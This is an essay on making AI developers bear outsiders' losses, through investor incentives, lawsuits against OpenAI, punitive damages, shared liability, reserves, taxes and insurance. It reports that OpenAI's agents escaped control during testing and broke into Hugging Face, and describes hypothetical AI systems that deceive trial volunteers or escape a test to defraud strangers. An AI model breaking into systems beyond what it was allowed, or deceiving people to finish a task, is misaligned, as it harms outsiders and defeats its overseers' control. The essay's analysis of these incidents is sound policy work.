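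The warnings did not stop investors from buying. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range it had announced, and listed them on the Nasdaq on 19 November. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares it had promised to staff and others, and the first trade was at $111.50 (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). The shares closed at just over $97 (Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026)).

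Anthropic's share price is a poor guide to how likely investors think a catastrophe is. Suppose they believe there is a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. If that happened, Anthropic's shares would be worthless, but so would cash, government bonds and other companies' shares, so this risk gives investors no reason to prefer one over another. In a discussion of Anthropic's debt, thezvi makes the same point about the company's shares and bonds. If the economy survives a disaster, shareholders can lose at most the price of their shares, however large the damage to others.

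On the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he said in a message that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduces. The promise makes sense only if he expects business pressure to work against safety at least sometimes. The founders hold a majority of the votes, which lets them either keep the promise or break it.

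### Shareholders and staff would be victims too

People who own or work for an AI company have some incentive to prevent a global catastrophe because they would suffer in it too. Suppose a safeguard costs the company $50 million and lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. An employee who owns 0.001% of the company would lose $500, which is worth it to anyone who values their own life at more than $500,000. US regulators use a value of somewhat over $10 million per life when they weigh safety rules.

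Now suppose the same 0.1-point reduction in the chance of losing 8 billion people requires a delay that costs $10 billion. The employee gives up $100,000, which is worthwhile only for someone who values their life at more than $100 million. A founder with 2% gives up $200 million, and would have to value their life at more than $200 billion. At $10 million per life, the reduction is worth $80 trillion to the public, far more than the delay costs. Self-interest can therefore support cheap safeguards but reject expensive ones that are clearly worth having.

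Shareholders who want the delay can't get it by selling, and selling doesn't reduce the danger to their own lives. They could vote for the delay, but Anthropic's founders control most ordinary votes and OpenAI has no public shareholders. A founder may also think a delay at one company achieves little. According to thezvi, Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together.

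Staff have more influence, because developers need researchers, who are scarce and can leave. Berkowitz and Phifer mention an Anthropic employee's resignation in September, with a dire warning about AI, as a source of the public fears around Altman's decision. Employees who care about strangers can resign or press for safeguards that self-interest alone would not justify. But staff who hold shares lose money when a delay lowers the price, which gives them a reason to oppose it. Anthropic's ownership rules weaken this incentive a little by giving employees some votes on special matters roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

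### Investors who own the victims as well

Most large investors own parts of many companies, including the ones an AI accident would damage. Suppose an investor holds the same percentage of every listed company. In the earlier misuse example, a $50 million safeguard prevented $500 million of expected harm, but only 2 percent of that harm fell on the developer. If another 30 percent falls on other listed companies, the investor's companies together bear 32 percent, or $160 million. That is more than the safeguard costs, so the investor would want the developer to buy it.

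Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing, and it agreed in September to buy Hugging Face. If Claude agents broke into Hugging Face next year, Nvidia would lose as Hugging Face's owner and could also lose as a part-owner of Anthropic.

But Nvidia also sells the chips. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal. Broad investors own the companies that will receive this money, so a slowdown costs them twice. If a safeguard permanently cut chip and cloud spending by $1 billion, half of which would have been profit for the suppliers, a broad investor would count another $500 million against it. That is more than the $160 million of harm avoided, so the investor would now oppose the safeguard.

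Fund managers also have little reason to press for safeguards that would make money for their clients. If a fund holds 5% of every company, the original safeguard would gain its clients $8 million and cost them $2.5 million. If the manager charges 0.03% a year, the extra $5.5 million raises its income by $1,650 a year. A serious campaign to change a developer's policy would cost far more, and every other fund would share the benefit without paying.

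An investor's portfolio leaves out most of what a catastrophe would destroy, including people's lives, public services and companies with no listed shares. Diversified ownership is therefore a more promising restraint on the risk of a cyberattack on large companies than on the risk of an epidemic.

### A reputation the whole industry shares

An accident at one developer can hurt the others. Anthropic told investors that even if its own models did no harm, a serious incident involving any advanced AI "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry", along with a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Investors treat the companies as connected. When OpenAI's revenue turned out to be lower than reported, two funds that hold semiconductor shares fell by 2 to 3% and Microsoft's and Nvidia's shares also slipped, according to Asianet Newsable. Those falls followed bad news about sales,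 so they don't show how far the effects of a safety incident would spread.

A shared reputation gives careful developers a reason to watch careless ones, but it weakens the reward for their own care. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 2% chance a year of causing a major accident. The chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. If one developer halves its risk, this falls only to 8.7%, so it pays the whole cost of the improvement while its reputation remains nearly as exposed as before. It might still gain customers as the safe choice, but a rival could also gain them by being faster.

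The chemical industry faced this problem after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. American chemical companies responded with a joint safety and environmental programme, Responsible Care. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. Members could benefit from the programme's reputation without meeting its standards, because it did not punish them for falling short.

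American nuclear operators did better after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it made managers answer to their peers. Rees also thought it mattered that a federal regulator with the power to close plants backed the institute. AI developers have made voluntary commitments, including a promise by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit outside evaluators. These commitments look more like Responsible Care than like the nuclear institute unless somebody can penalise a company that breaks them.

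### Customers who act for strangers

Some customers will pay more to spare strangers harm, but for others a small price increase outweighs that concern. *Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports an experiment in 26 American grocery stores. Sales of the two most popular bulk coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried a label promising better terms for growers. When the stores raised the price of the labelled coffees by 8 or 9%, sales of the more expensive one held up, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30%.

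Coffee shoppers had advantages that AI customers lack. They could see from the label which product was better for the growers, and they had an alternative within reach. After July 2026, a customer who wanted to punish OpenAI for the attack had to find a developer with a better record, and within weeks Anthropic had disclosed breaches of its own. Switching developers also costs a business far more than switching coffees costs a shopper. Buyers did abandon mining companies after activists were killed, but the reports in those cases named a victim and a company, and other mines could supply the same metal.

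Protest does not always influence customers and investors. Protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares rose 17%. In Delangue's case, the march and the surge in uploads showed support for Hugging Face and for open models, but OpenAI could not tell from either how many of its paying customers had left.

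## Making developers pay for outsiders' losses: lawsuits, reserves and taxes

Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI instead of relying on its goodwill. Lawsuits can force a developer to pay for the losses of people who have no contract with it, which raises the share returned (*s*). But courts can do this only under certain conditions, and some harms are larger than any developer could pay for. Lawyers and economists have therefore proposed charging developers earlier, or charging several of them together.

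### What a lawsuit needs

To recover damages, an outsider must have suffered an identifiable loss and must prove that the developer caused it. The law must also recognise a duty that the developer broke, and the developer must have enough money to pay.

The authors who sued Anthropic over pirated books met all of these conditions. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. It had downloaded them from online pirate libraries, so lawyers could match the files with the US copyright register. A judge had ruled in June that training a model on books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not, so the authors could point to a duty Anthropic had broken. Investors had just valued Anthropic at $183 billion, so it could afford to pay.

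US copyright law also spared the authors from proving how much each had lost. A court can award $750 or more for each copied work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For 500,000 books, that is between $375 million and $75 billion, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle. If each author had lost the sale of one copy, the settlement paid them far more than they lost. But it covered only the pirated copies, not any sales authors lose to machine-written books.

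Few laws set a sum owed for each victim in this way. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google for defamation in 2025. It says that Google's AI-written search summaries falsely told people the state's attorney general was suing the company, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. The victim is identifiable and Google can certainly pay, but cause and duty are open to dispute. Wolf River has to show that particular customers left because of the summary. It probably also has to show that Google was careless, and courts have little experience judging carelessness when software writes enormous numbers of summaries that nobody checks before they appear. Mark Walters, a radio host, lost a similar case against OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false claim about him had not believed it. Wolf River's case looks stronger on that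 point if its customers believed the summaries.

### Three suits against OpenAI

Two plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Florida had already sued over ChatGPT and later cited the attack in its case.

| | LASST, a legal nonprofit | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 1 June 2026 |
| Main harm alleged | The attack, and what LASST spent responding to it | The attack and other incidents during testing | ChatGPT's effects on users and on people they hurt |
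| Main claims | Illegal access to computers, unfair competition | Public nuisance, unfair competition | Deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, public nuisance |
| Remedies sought | Court orders | Court orders, restitution, surrender of profits, penalties of $2,500 per violation | Damages, court orders, restitution, penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation |
| Status in mid-November | No ruling on OpenAI's liability | No ruling on OpenAI's liability | In state court, with a request for a temporary injunction |

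The lawsuit against OpenAI by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) relies on a California law that forbids people to knowingly access computers without permission. OpenAI cannot defend itself by arguing that its agents chose to attack Hugging Face by themselves. Under another California law, in force since January 2026, "it shall not be a defense... that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm" when someone sues a company that developed, modified or used an AI system (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, and LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

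LASST's own loss may be the weakest part of its case, because the agents did not break into its computers. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to explain the attack to regulators and the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, when a medical association sued an insurer under the state's unfair competition law. LASST uses the same law and argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", as Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under that law, but LASST wants a judge to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to make the company change how it develops models. OpenAI calls the suit "completely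 without merit".

A state can sue without showing a loss of its own. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims that OpenAI endangered the public by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it misled people about its safeguards. California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) counts the attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed attacks. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

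The penalties could be very small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. Eighty violations at $2,500 each would cost the two named defendants $400,000 in total, which OpenAI earns in about four minutes. If the court instead counted one violation for every Californian who relied on a misleading safety claim, and a million people had done so, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. State attorneys general have won large sums from technology companies before. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a $17 billion settlement with a coalition of them over harm to children's mental health, and accepted an independent auditor. But Meta's victims were numerous and mostly its own users.

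Hugging Face would not receive damages from either suit over the attack. OpenAI may not have earned anything from the attack that a court could make it give up, since the agents were taking a test and nobody was paying for the work. A court order that slowed or changed OpenAI's research could cost it far more than the penalties, and that cost would count towards the share returned even if no victim received any money.

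Florida's suit makes the most far-reaching demands. Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) claims that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing that it could encourage suicide and violence, and it seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The state acted after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of shooting eight people, two of whom died, at Florida State University in April 2025. On 28 September 2026 it asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. Its lawyers quoted Altman's calls for government action and wrote that OpenAI had asked to be restrained (WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026)).

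A federal judge had already sent Florida's case against OpenAI back to state court. In *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, Tom's Hardware doubts that an injunction would have force outside the state, where OpenAI trains its models. Using Altman's warnings as evidence could also lead executives to say less about the dangers they see, if they expect their words to appear in a complaint.

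### When the damage exceeds the company's value

A company is *judgment-proof* when it owes more in damages than it can pay, so that any harm beyond that point costs it nothing further. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the White House on AI, gives an example that Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes. Someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, at a time when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. Even if the victims prove everything and win every case, Anthropic's owners can lose only the $800 billion. The share returned therefore cannot exceed

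*s* = 0.8 / 5 = 0.16.

A safeguard that lowered the chance of this attack by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $5 billion to society (0.001 × $5 trillion) but at most $0.8 billion to Anthropic (0.001 × $800 billion). A developer that cared only about its own losses would turn down the safeguard at any price between those two figures.

Anthropic has grown since Ball wrote. Its share sale in November implied a value of $1.1 trillion, which would put the ceiling on *s* at 0.22. But much of a developer's value is expected profit, which would vanish in a catastrophe and so couldn't be paid to victims. Baker assumes that a company worth $800 billion would be bankrupt once it owed $400 billion. On that assumption, shareholders would lose the full $800 billion, but victims would recover at most 8 cents per dollar of damage.

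Baker uses the $400 billion as the company's maximum loss and works out what it would spend on safety if the attack had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. The expected harm is $500 million to society and $40 million to the company. In his model, the first dollars spent on safety reduce the risk most, and his figures fit a curve on which every $20 million cuts it tenfold. The company spends $13.3 million, leaving about $109 million of expected harm to society. The best amount for society would be $35.2 million, which would reduce that harm to $8.7 million. The company counts only 8% of the harm but spends 38% of the ideal amount, because the most effective measures come first and pay for themselves even at a low *s*. The cap discourages it from spending the last $22 million, which would prevent another $100 million of expected harm.

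The cap also removes any reason to limit the size of a disaster. Suppose a measure would halve the damage from the attack, from $5 trillion to $2.5 trillion, without making the attack less likely. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, the measure would be worth $2.5 billion to society and nothing to a company that would be bankrupt either way.

Many serious harms fall below the cap. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer worth $800 billion could in principle pay for all of the first, but only 5% of the second. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. The people who run the developer would die too, but the law professor Gabriel Weil said on the podcast AXRP (*Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024)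 that the law should also make them take everyone else's loss into account.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil faults current American law for requiring victims to prove negligence and for tightly limiting punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's loss. He would let courts award punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay before a catastrophe occurs.

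Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers, so it hides the danger from the people it recruits, and several fall ill. They can sue for their injuries. But the case also shows that the system deceives people to finish its task, and a more capable system with the same fault might do damage that nobody could pay for. The court would also charge the developer for that risk. Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that he wants developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

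A simplified calculation shows what this would mean for Ball's $5 trillion disaster. Say a way of running AI agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it each year, and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $20 million accident for which a court can make the developer pay. The disaster adds $500 million a year of expected harm. To make the developer pay that amount on average, a court would have to add

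$500 million / 0.01 = $50 billion

to the damages for the small accident. An $800 billion company could pay that, and would expect to lose 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million a year. The cap on *s* would no longer protect it.

American courts would not award anything like that today. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the victim's loss will seldom be constitutional. Nine times a $20 million loss is $180 million, which would add only $1.8 million a year to the developer's expected payments. Weil's proposal would therefore need a change in the law and probably a new view of the constitutional limit. A legislature could help by stating the purpose of the extra damages.

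A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If it put the chance of the disaster at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the award would be $500 billion. Lawyers on both sides would hire experts to sway the jury's estimate, with more money at stake than in almost any trial in history.

Developers could reduce these awards without making a catastrophe less likely. They could train their agents to avoid the small, visible accidents that lead to lawsuits, which would remove the warnings but not the underlying fault. A court could limit this problem by imposing large awards only for accidents that share a cause with the catastrophe, so that developers could avoid them only by removing the cause. For most kinds of failure, researchers do not yet know which accidents those are.

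The method also depends on someone suing over the small accident. Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff after July, but it declined to sue. Weil's rule would have made Delangue's position much stronger when he asked for $100 million of computing power, because OpenAI would have risked a far larger court award by refusing. But the rule would have given OpenAI an equally strong reason to settle quietly and keep the next incident secret.

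Punitive damages suit loss of control better than biological misuse. If an agent breaks into a company, the company has losses it can sue over. But when Anthropic blocks someone trying to develop a biological weapon, nobody is hurt, so there is no lawsuit in which a court could award punitive damages.

### Liability shared among developers

Friedman proposes that if a developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the other developers should cover the rest. He calls this *shared residual liability* and models it on state guaranty funds, through which American insurance companies pay the claims of an insurer that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on how risky that developer is.

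Take five equally risky developers, each able to pay $800 billion.

| | Accident costing $1.6 trillion | Accident costing $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by the developer that caused it | $800B | $800B |
| Paid by each of the other four | $200B | $800B |
| Left with the victims | $0 | $1,000B |
| Value to one developer of making the other four safer by 0.1 percentage points each | $0.8B | $3.2B |

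The careless developer loses $800 billion with or without the scheme, so its own incentive stays the same, but the other four now have a reason to restrain it. As the last row shows, a developer that invented a good safety tool would gain by giving it to its rivals, whereas today it would be helping them at its own expense. Friedman expects developers to share such tools, agree on standards and form joint insurance funds that charge careless members more. He would add an exemption from competition law in case regulators treated those agreements as a cartel.

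The scheme therefore works only if developers can find out what their rivals are doing and influence it. Developers guard their methods closely, and they can't threaten to take their business elsewhere, as a rival's customers can. Banks have shared the cost of failures through the deposit insurance fund for decades, and they paid the special charge after Silicon Valley Bank failed, yet there is little sign that other banks had tried to make it change course. Nuclear operators are a more encouraging precedent. Under a law passed before Three Mile Island, each operator has to contribute if an accident at anyone's plant costs more than the plant's insurance covers. Operators do inspect one another, but with a regulator backing the inspections.

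To address the worry that a developer will take more risks if others have to pay, Friedman argues that the others should pay nothing until the responsible developer has run out of money. He concedes that waiting that long might be unwise if the developer was close to an important safety discovery or if its technology would pass to less careful owners. In that case, the others could step in earlier and treat their help as a loan. He also argues that any remaining moral hazard gives the others more reason to watch the developer.

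His formula for dividing the bill is less convincing. It would estimate risk from inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters in a model (the values that training adjusts) and revenue from AI products. These mostly measure size, so a developer that halved its risk without shrinking would still pay the same share. And for a $5 trillion accident, the scheme would bankrupt all five developers, including the four that had done nothing wrong, when governments might need their help.

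### Reserves without loss data

Bank regulators require banks to hold capital against losses before those losses happen. A similar rule for AI would require each developer to hold reserves in proportion to the risk of its activities. The reserves would have to be safe assets, such as government bonds, kept separate from the rest of the business and pledged to victims. Ordinary shareholders' equity would not work, because a developer's equity largely represents future profits and expensive chips, which would lose value after a disaster.

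Reserves would help most with mid-sized harms. A $20 billion fund would pay in full for a $20 billion cyberattack but would cover only 0.4% of Ball's $5 trillion. Covering a tenth of the $5 trillion would take $500 billion. If investors want 5 percentage points more than government bonds pay, holding that $500 billion would cost $25 billion a year, to cover an expected loss of $500 million a year.

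A reserve requirement also encourages developers to be careful only if safer activities need smaller reserves, which requires something like Basel's risk weights. Banks can estimate those weights because loans default regularly. A bank that makes 1,000 similar loans a year, 2% of which default, has data on about 100 defaults after five years. The five largest AI developers have perhaps 15 company-years of experience with highly capable models and have had no catastrophes. By the usual statistical test, that record rules out only a yearly chance above about 18% per developer. Risks of 10% and 0.01% are both consistent with it, although the right reserve would differ a thousandfold.

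Regulators could base the weights on smaller accidents, such as the loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI reported to California. If one developer had five times as many incidents per test as another, it would be reasonable to give it a higher weight. Regulators would still need to guess how often a small failure turns into a large one. Each reported incident would also raise a developer's reserves, which could discourage searches like the one Anthropic made after OpenAI's admission, when it found its own breaches. Audits could reduce that problem, but auditors would need access to test records that developers now keep private.

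Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, would ask experts instead, including those who work for the developers. To get honest answers, he suggests the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of the experts put a risk above 1% a year when the group had predicted that only 20% would, those 30% earn a bonus. An honest answer has the best chance of being surprisingly common because people tend to think their own opinion is more widespread than others think it is.

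Such a method can reveal what experts believe, but not whether they are right, and they disagree widely. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. The bonus would also have to outweigh what an expert's employer saves when the estimate falls, unless the group was so large that no single answer could change the estimate much.

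Crude risk weights might still be better than none. The weights in the first Basel accord did not come from careful statistics either, and banks soon exploited them. AI developers could exploit theirs by training several models just below a size limit or by moving risky tests to a subsidiary abroad. A regulator that started with crude weights would have to keep revising them, as the Basel Committee has done for almost 40 years.

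### A tax paid before the harm

A tax on risky development avoids the judgment-proof problem because the developer pays a modest amount every year instead of facing damages it could not afford after a disaster. In Baker's example, the expected harm is $500 million a year, and lawsuits would recover at most 16% of that, or $80 million. A tax of $420 million a year would make up the difference. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was 40 times that amount.

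The tax has to fall when the risk falls. Suppose a safeguard halves the chance of the disaster. The tax drops by $210 million a year and the expected damages drop by $40 million, so the developer gains $250 million, the same amount society gains. A tax on AI revenue could raise the same $420 million but would not fall when the developer added the safeguard. It would make AI more expensive and would reduce the risk only by reducing how much AI is used.

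Trout's scheme is close to such a tax. Developers would pay the government a fee based on their estimated risk, and the government would cover catastrophes that no private insurer could. The fees would depend on the same expert estimates as his risk weights. If the experts were wrong by a factor of ten, the $500 million of expected harm could be $50 million or $5 billion, and the tax would be far too high or far too low. But even a tax that is much too low would push the developer to reduce risk, unlike a lawsuit that begins after the developer has gone bankrupt.

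A national tax would not apply to developers in other countries, so some risky work might move abroad or foreign developers might gain customers. With a tax of $420 million a year, these effects seem unlikely to matter much to companies that spend many billions on computing. They would matter more if the estimated risk were ten times higher, which is also when the tax would be most needed.

### Would liability slow useful development?

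The main economic argument against making developers pay for all the harm their models cause is that developers don't receive all the benefits. Suppose a model would produce $10 billion of benefits, of which its developer would earn $3 billion, and $4 billion of expected harm to outsiders. Society would gain $6 billion from its release. But a developer that was *strictly liable*, meaning that it paid for the harm however careful it had been, would expect to lose $1 billion and so wouldn't release the model.

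Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, favours negligence partly for this reason, because courts can consider a risky activity's wider benefits when deciding what care was reasonable. Under that rule, a developer that had taken reasonable care would pay nothing and release the model. But if the expected harm were $12 billion, the release would leave society worse off, and a careful developer would still earn $3 billion from it unless a court treated the release itself as careless. A victim must also name a precaution that the developer should have taken, which is hard if nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably stay within its limits.

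Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a "gap-filler" until governments write proper safety rules. For Weil, the basic problem is that developers create risks that other people bear, and he argues that liability addresses it directly, without a regulator who knows the right precaution in advance. Regulators may be slow and know less than the companies they oversee. Liability, however, does the least for the catastrophes that worry Weil most, unless lawmakers adopt something like the punitive damages he proposes. To address the objection about lost benefits, a government could also keep liability strict and subsidise models whose benefits go mainly to others, such as tools for medical research.

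### Blaming developers for what users do

The other main objection concerns misuse. When Florida opened a criminal investigation after the university shooting, OpenAI answered that ChatGPT was a general-purpose tool with hundreds of millions of legitimate users and was not responsible for the crime (Engadget, *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, 2026). *Liability for Misuse of Models* summarises Ball's broader version of the argument. Ball argues that if a fraudster uses the telephone to cheat thousands of people, the victims can't sue the telephone company. Similarly, an electricity company may have to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer misuses the electricity.

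The comparison with a telephone company is fair for many uses of AI, since someone who writes a threatening letter with a chatbot could have written it without one. It is weaker when the model supplies a skill that the user lacks. Unlike a telephone company, which only carries calls, an AI developer trains its model to answer some requests and refuse others, and can often detect misuse while it happens. The person who misused the model also rarely has the money to pay for the harm, so the loss would otherwise stay with the victim, who could have done even less than the developer to prevent it. But if developers were liable for every crime committed with their models, they would have reason to refuse many honest requests and store everyone's conversations, and Anthropic's customers have already shown how much they dislike such measures.

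Ball's compromise is a *safe harbour*, which protects a company from lawsuits if it meets a condition. A government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that chose to take part and passed would not be liable when customers misused their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The share of losses that developers bear for most misuse would then fall towards zero, and safety would depend on how strict the standards were. Since developers could choose among several standard-setters, those bodies would be tempted to compete by being lenient. To counter this, Ball would let the government revoke a lenient body's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified.

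He would not extend the safe harbour to cases where a developer loses control of its model. His paper, written before the Hugging Face attack, imagined an OpenAI model that escaped from a test and began to defraud strangers. He wrote that OpenAI "could and likely should face tort liability for this". People who oppose holding developers liable for users' crimes can still support the suits over the July attack, because no user was involved.

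Ball also suggests that the protection could end or weaken above some level of harm, for example $500 million of property damage. *Liability for Misuse of Models* calls such a limit essential and proposes a much lower one, starting at two to three times the median of very large American jury awards, or about $50 million to $70 million. It would also require the standard-setting bodies to put up their own money, which they could lose, and developers to carry insurance, so that insurers would have a reason to examine the developers' tests.

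## What insurers will and will not cover

Liability insurance pays the damages that a policyholder owes to other people. An insurer that covers an AI developer therefore loses money when the developer's models harm outsiders, and it sets its price before the harm happens. This could in principle make developers pay in advance for outsiders' losses, as a tax would, without a new law. But in 2025 and 2026, insurers mostly limited how much AI risk they took on.

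### How a premium could price outsiders' losses

Suppose a developer buys a policy that pays up to $100 million in damages to outsiders. The insurer thinks there is a 2% chance each year of a claim that uses up the whole policy, so it expects to pay an average of $2 million a year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reports that insurers typically aim to pay out 40 to 60% of their premiums in claims, with the rest covering expenses, profit and capital for bad years. An insurer aiming for 50% would charge this developer $4 million a year. If the developer adds safeguards that the insurer believes will halve the risk, the premium falls to $2 million. The developer then saves $2 million a year, even in years without a claim.

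An insurer can reward caution with lower premiums only if it can see a developer's safeguards and judge them correctly. Otherwise, careful and careless developers pay the same premium, and a fully insured developer gains nothing from being careful. Economists call this loss of caution *moral hazard*. The insurer also charges only for losses the developer is legally liable for. If courts don't hold developers responsible for what users do with their models, the premium will barely reflect misuse, however much harm it does. Policies also have limits. Under a $100 million limit, a $100 billion accident costs the insurer no more than a $100 million one.

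### What insurers removed from ordinary policies

Most businesses in the United States rely on commercial general liability insurance, which covers claims for injuries, damaged property and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some copying in advertisements. In late 2025 three large insurers, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from their liability policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Berkley's wording would bar claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even in a product that merely contains it. AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions but wanted the option for later.

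In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most US commercial insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) includes Verisk's description of three forms.

| Form | Cover it changes | Injury and property damage | Personal and advertising injury |
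|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Removed | Removed |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Kept | Removed |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Removed | Not affected |

Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells one customer to wire a lamp in a way that starts a fire, and tells another that a rival shop sells stolen goods. If the shop's policy includes CG 40 47, the shop would have to pay both claims itself. If it includes CG 40 48 instead, the insurer would still pay for the fire but not for the defamation. Defamation claims can be large. Wolf River Electric wants more than $110 million from Google, an amount few other businesses could pay without insurance.

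By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. This number is a poor measure of how many businesses have lost cover, because an insurer can file an exclusion and never use it. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to sell insurers evidence about AI risk, makes this point in an interview in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), but she believes many companies have lost protection without noticing.

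Not all of the insurance industry favours exclusions. In October Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Marsh negotiates for the clients who would lose cover. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers have mostly clarified their existing wording instead of excluding AI. That wording is hard to apply to AI agents because most cyber policies assume a break-in. If a company gives an agent access to its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent exploits one and exposes customers' data, there may have been no intruder and no unauthorised access.

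Exclusions have mixed effects on outsiders. A business that must itself pay for its chatbot's mistakes has more reason to choose a reliable one, but if it can't pay, the loss stays with the person harmed.

### One faulty model, thousands of claims

Insurers can predict their total claims fairly well when the claims are independent, meaning that one claim doesn't make another more likely. An insurer with 10,000 business clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim because of an AI model's mistake, expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, the number will almost always fall between 70 and 130, so $130 million is enough for nearly any year.

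Suppose instead that all 10,000 clients use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of a fault that affects all of them at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. To be sure of paying, it would need about $10 billion of capital, and its clients would have to cover the cost of holding that capital through their premiums.

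The insurer could reduce the problem by choosing clients that use different models. If it spread them evenly across five models with unrelated faults, a single fault would cost it $2 billion. Property insurers similarly avoid covering too many houses on one stretch of coast. But businesses rely on only a few leading developers, whose models may share weaknesses.

Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. AI Central contrasts this with a failure in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once, which Kalinich called "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". A Verisk executive told Reuters that some insurers are discussing exclusions for this kind of risk.

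### How much cover developers can buy

The table compares the available insurance with a harm of $1 trillion, which is a fifth of the cyberattack in Ball's example.

| | Amount | Share of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's largest policy for errors by AI models | $50M | 0.005% |
| Loss from one company that insurers could absorb, according to Kalinich | $400M–$500M | 0.04–0.05% |
| Most cover any company has from all its policies, according to Trout | At most $20B | 2% |
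| Capital of all US property and casualty insurers | $1.1T | 110% |

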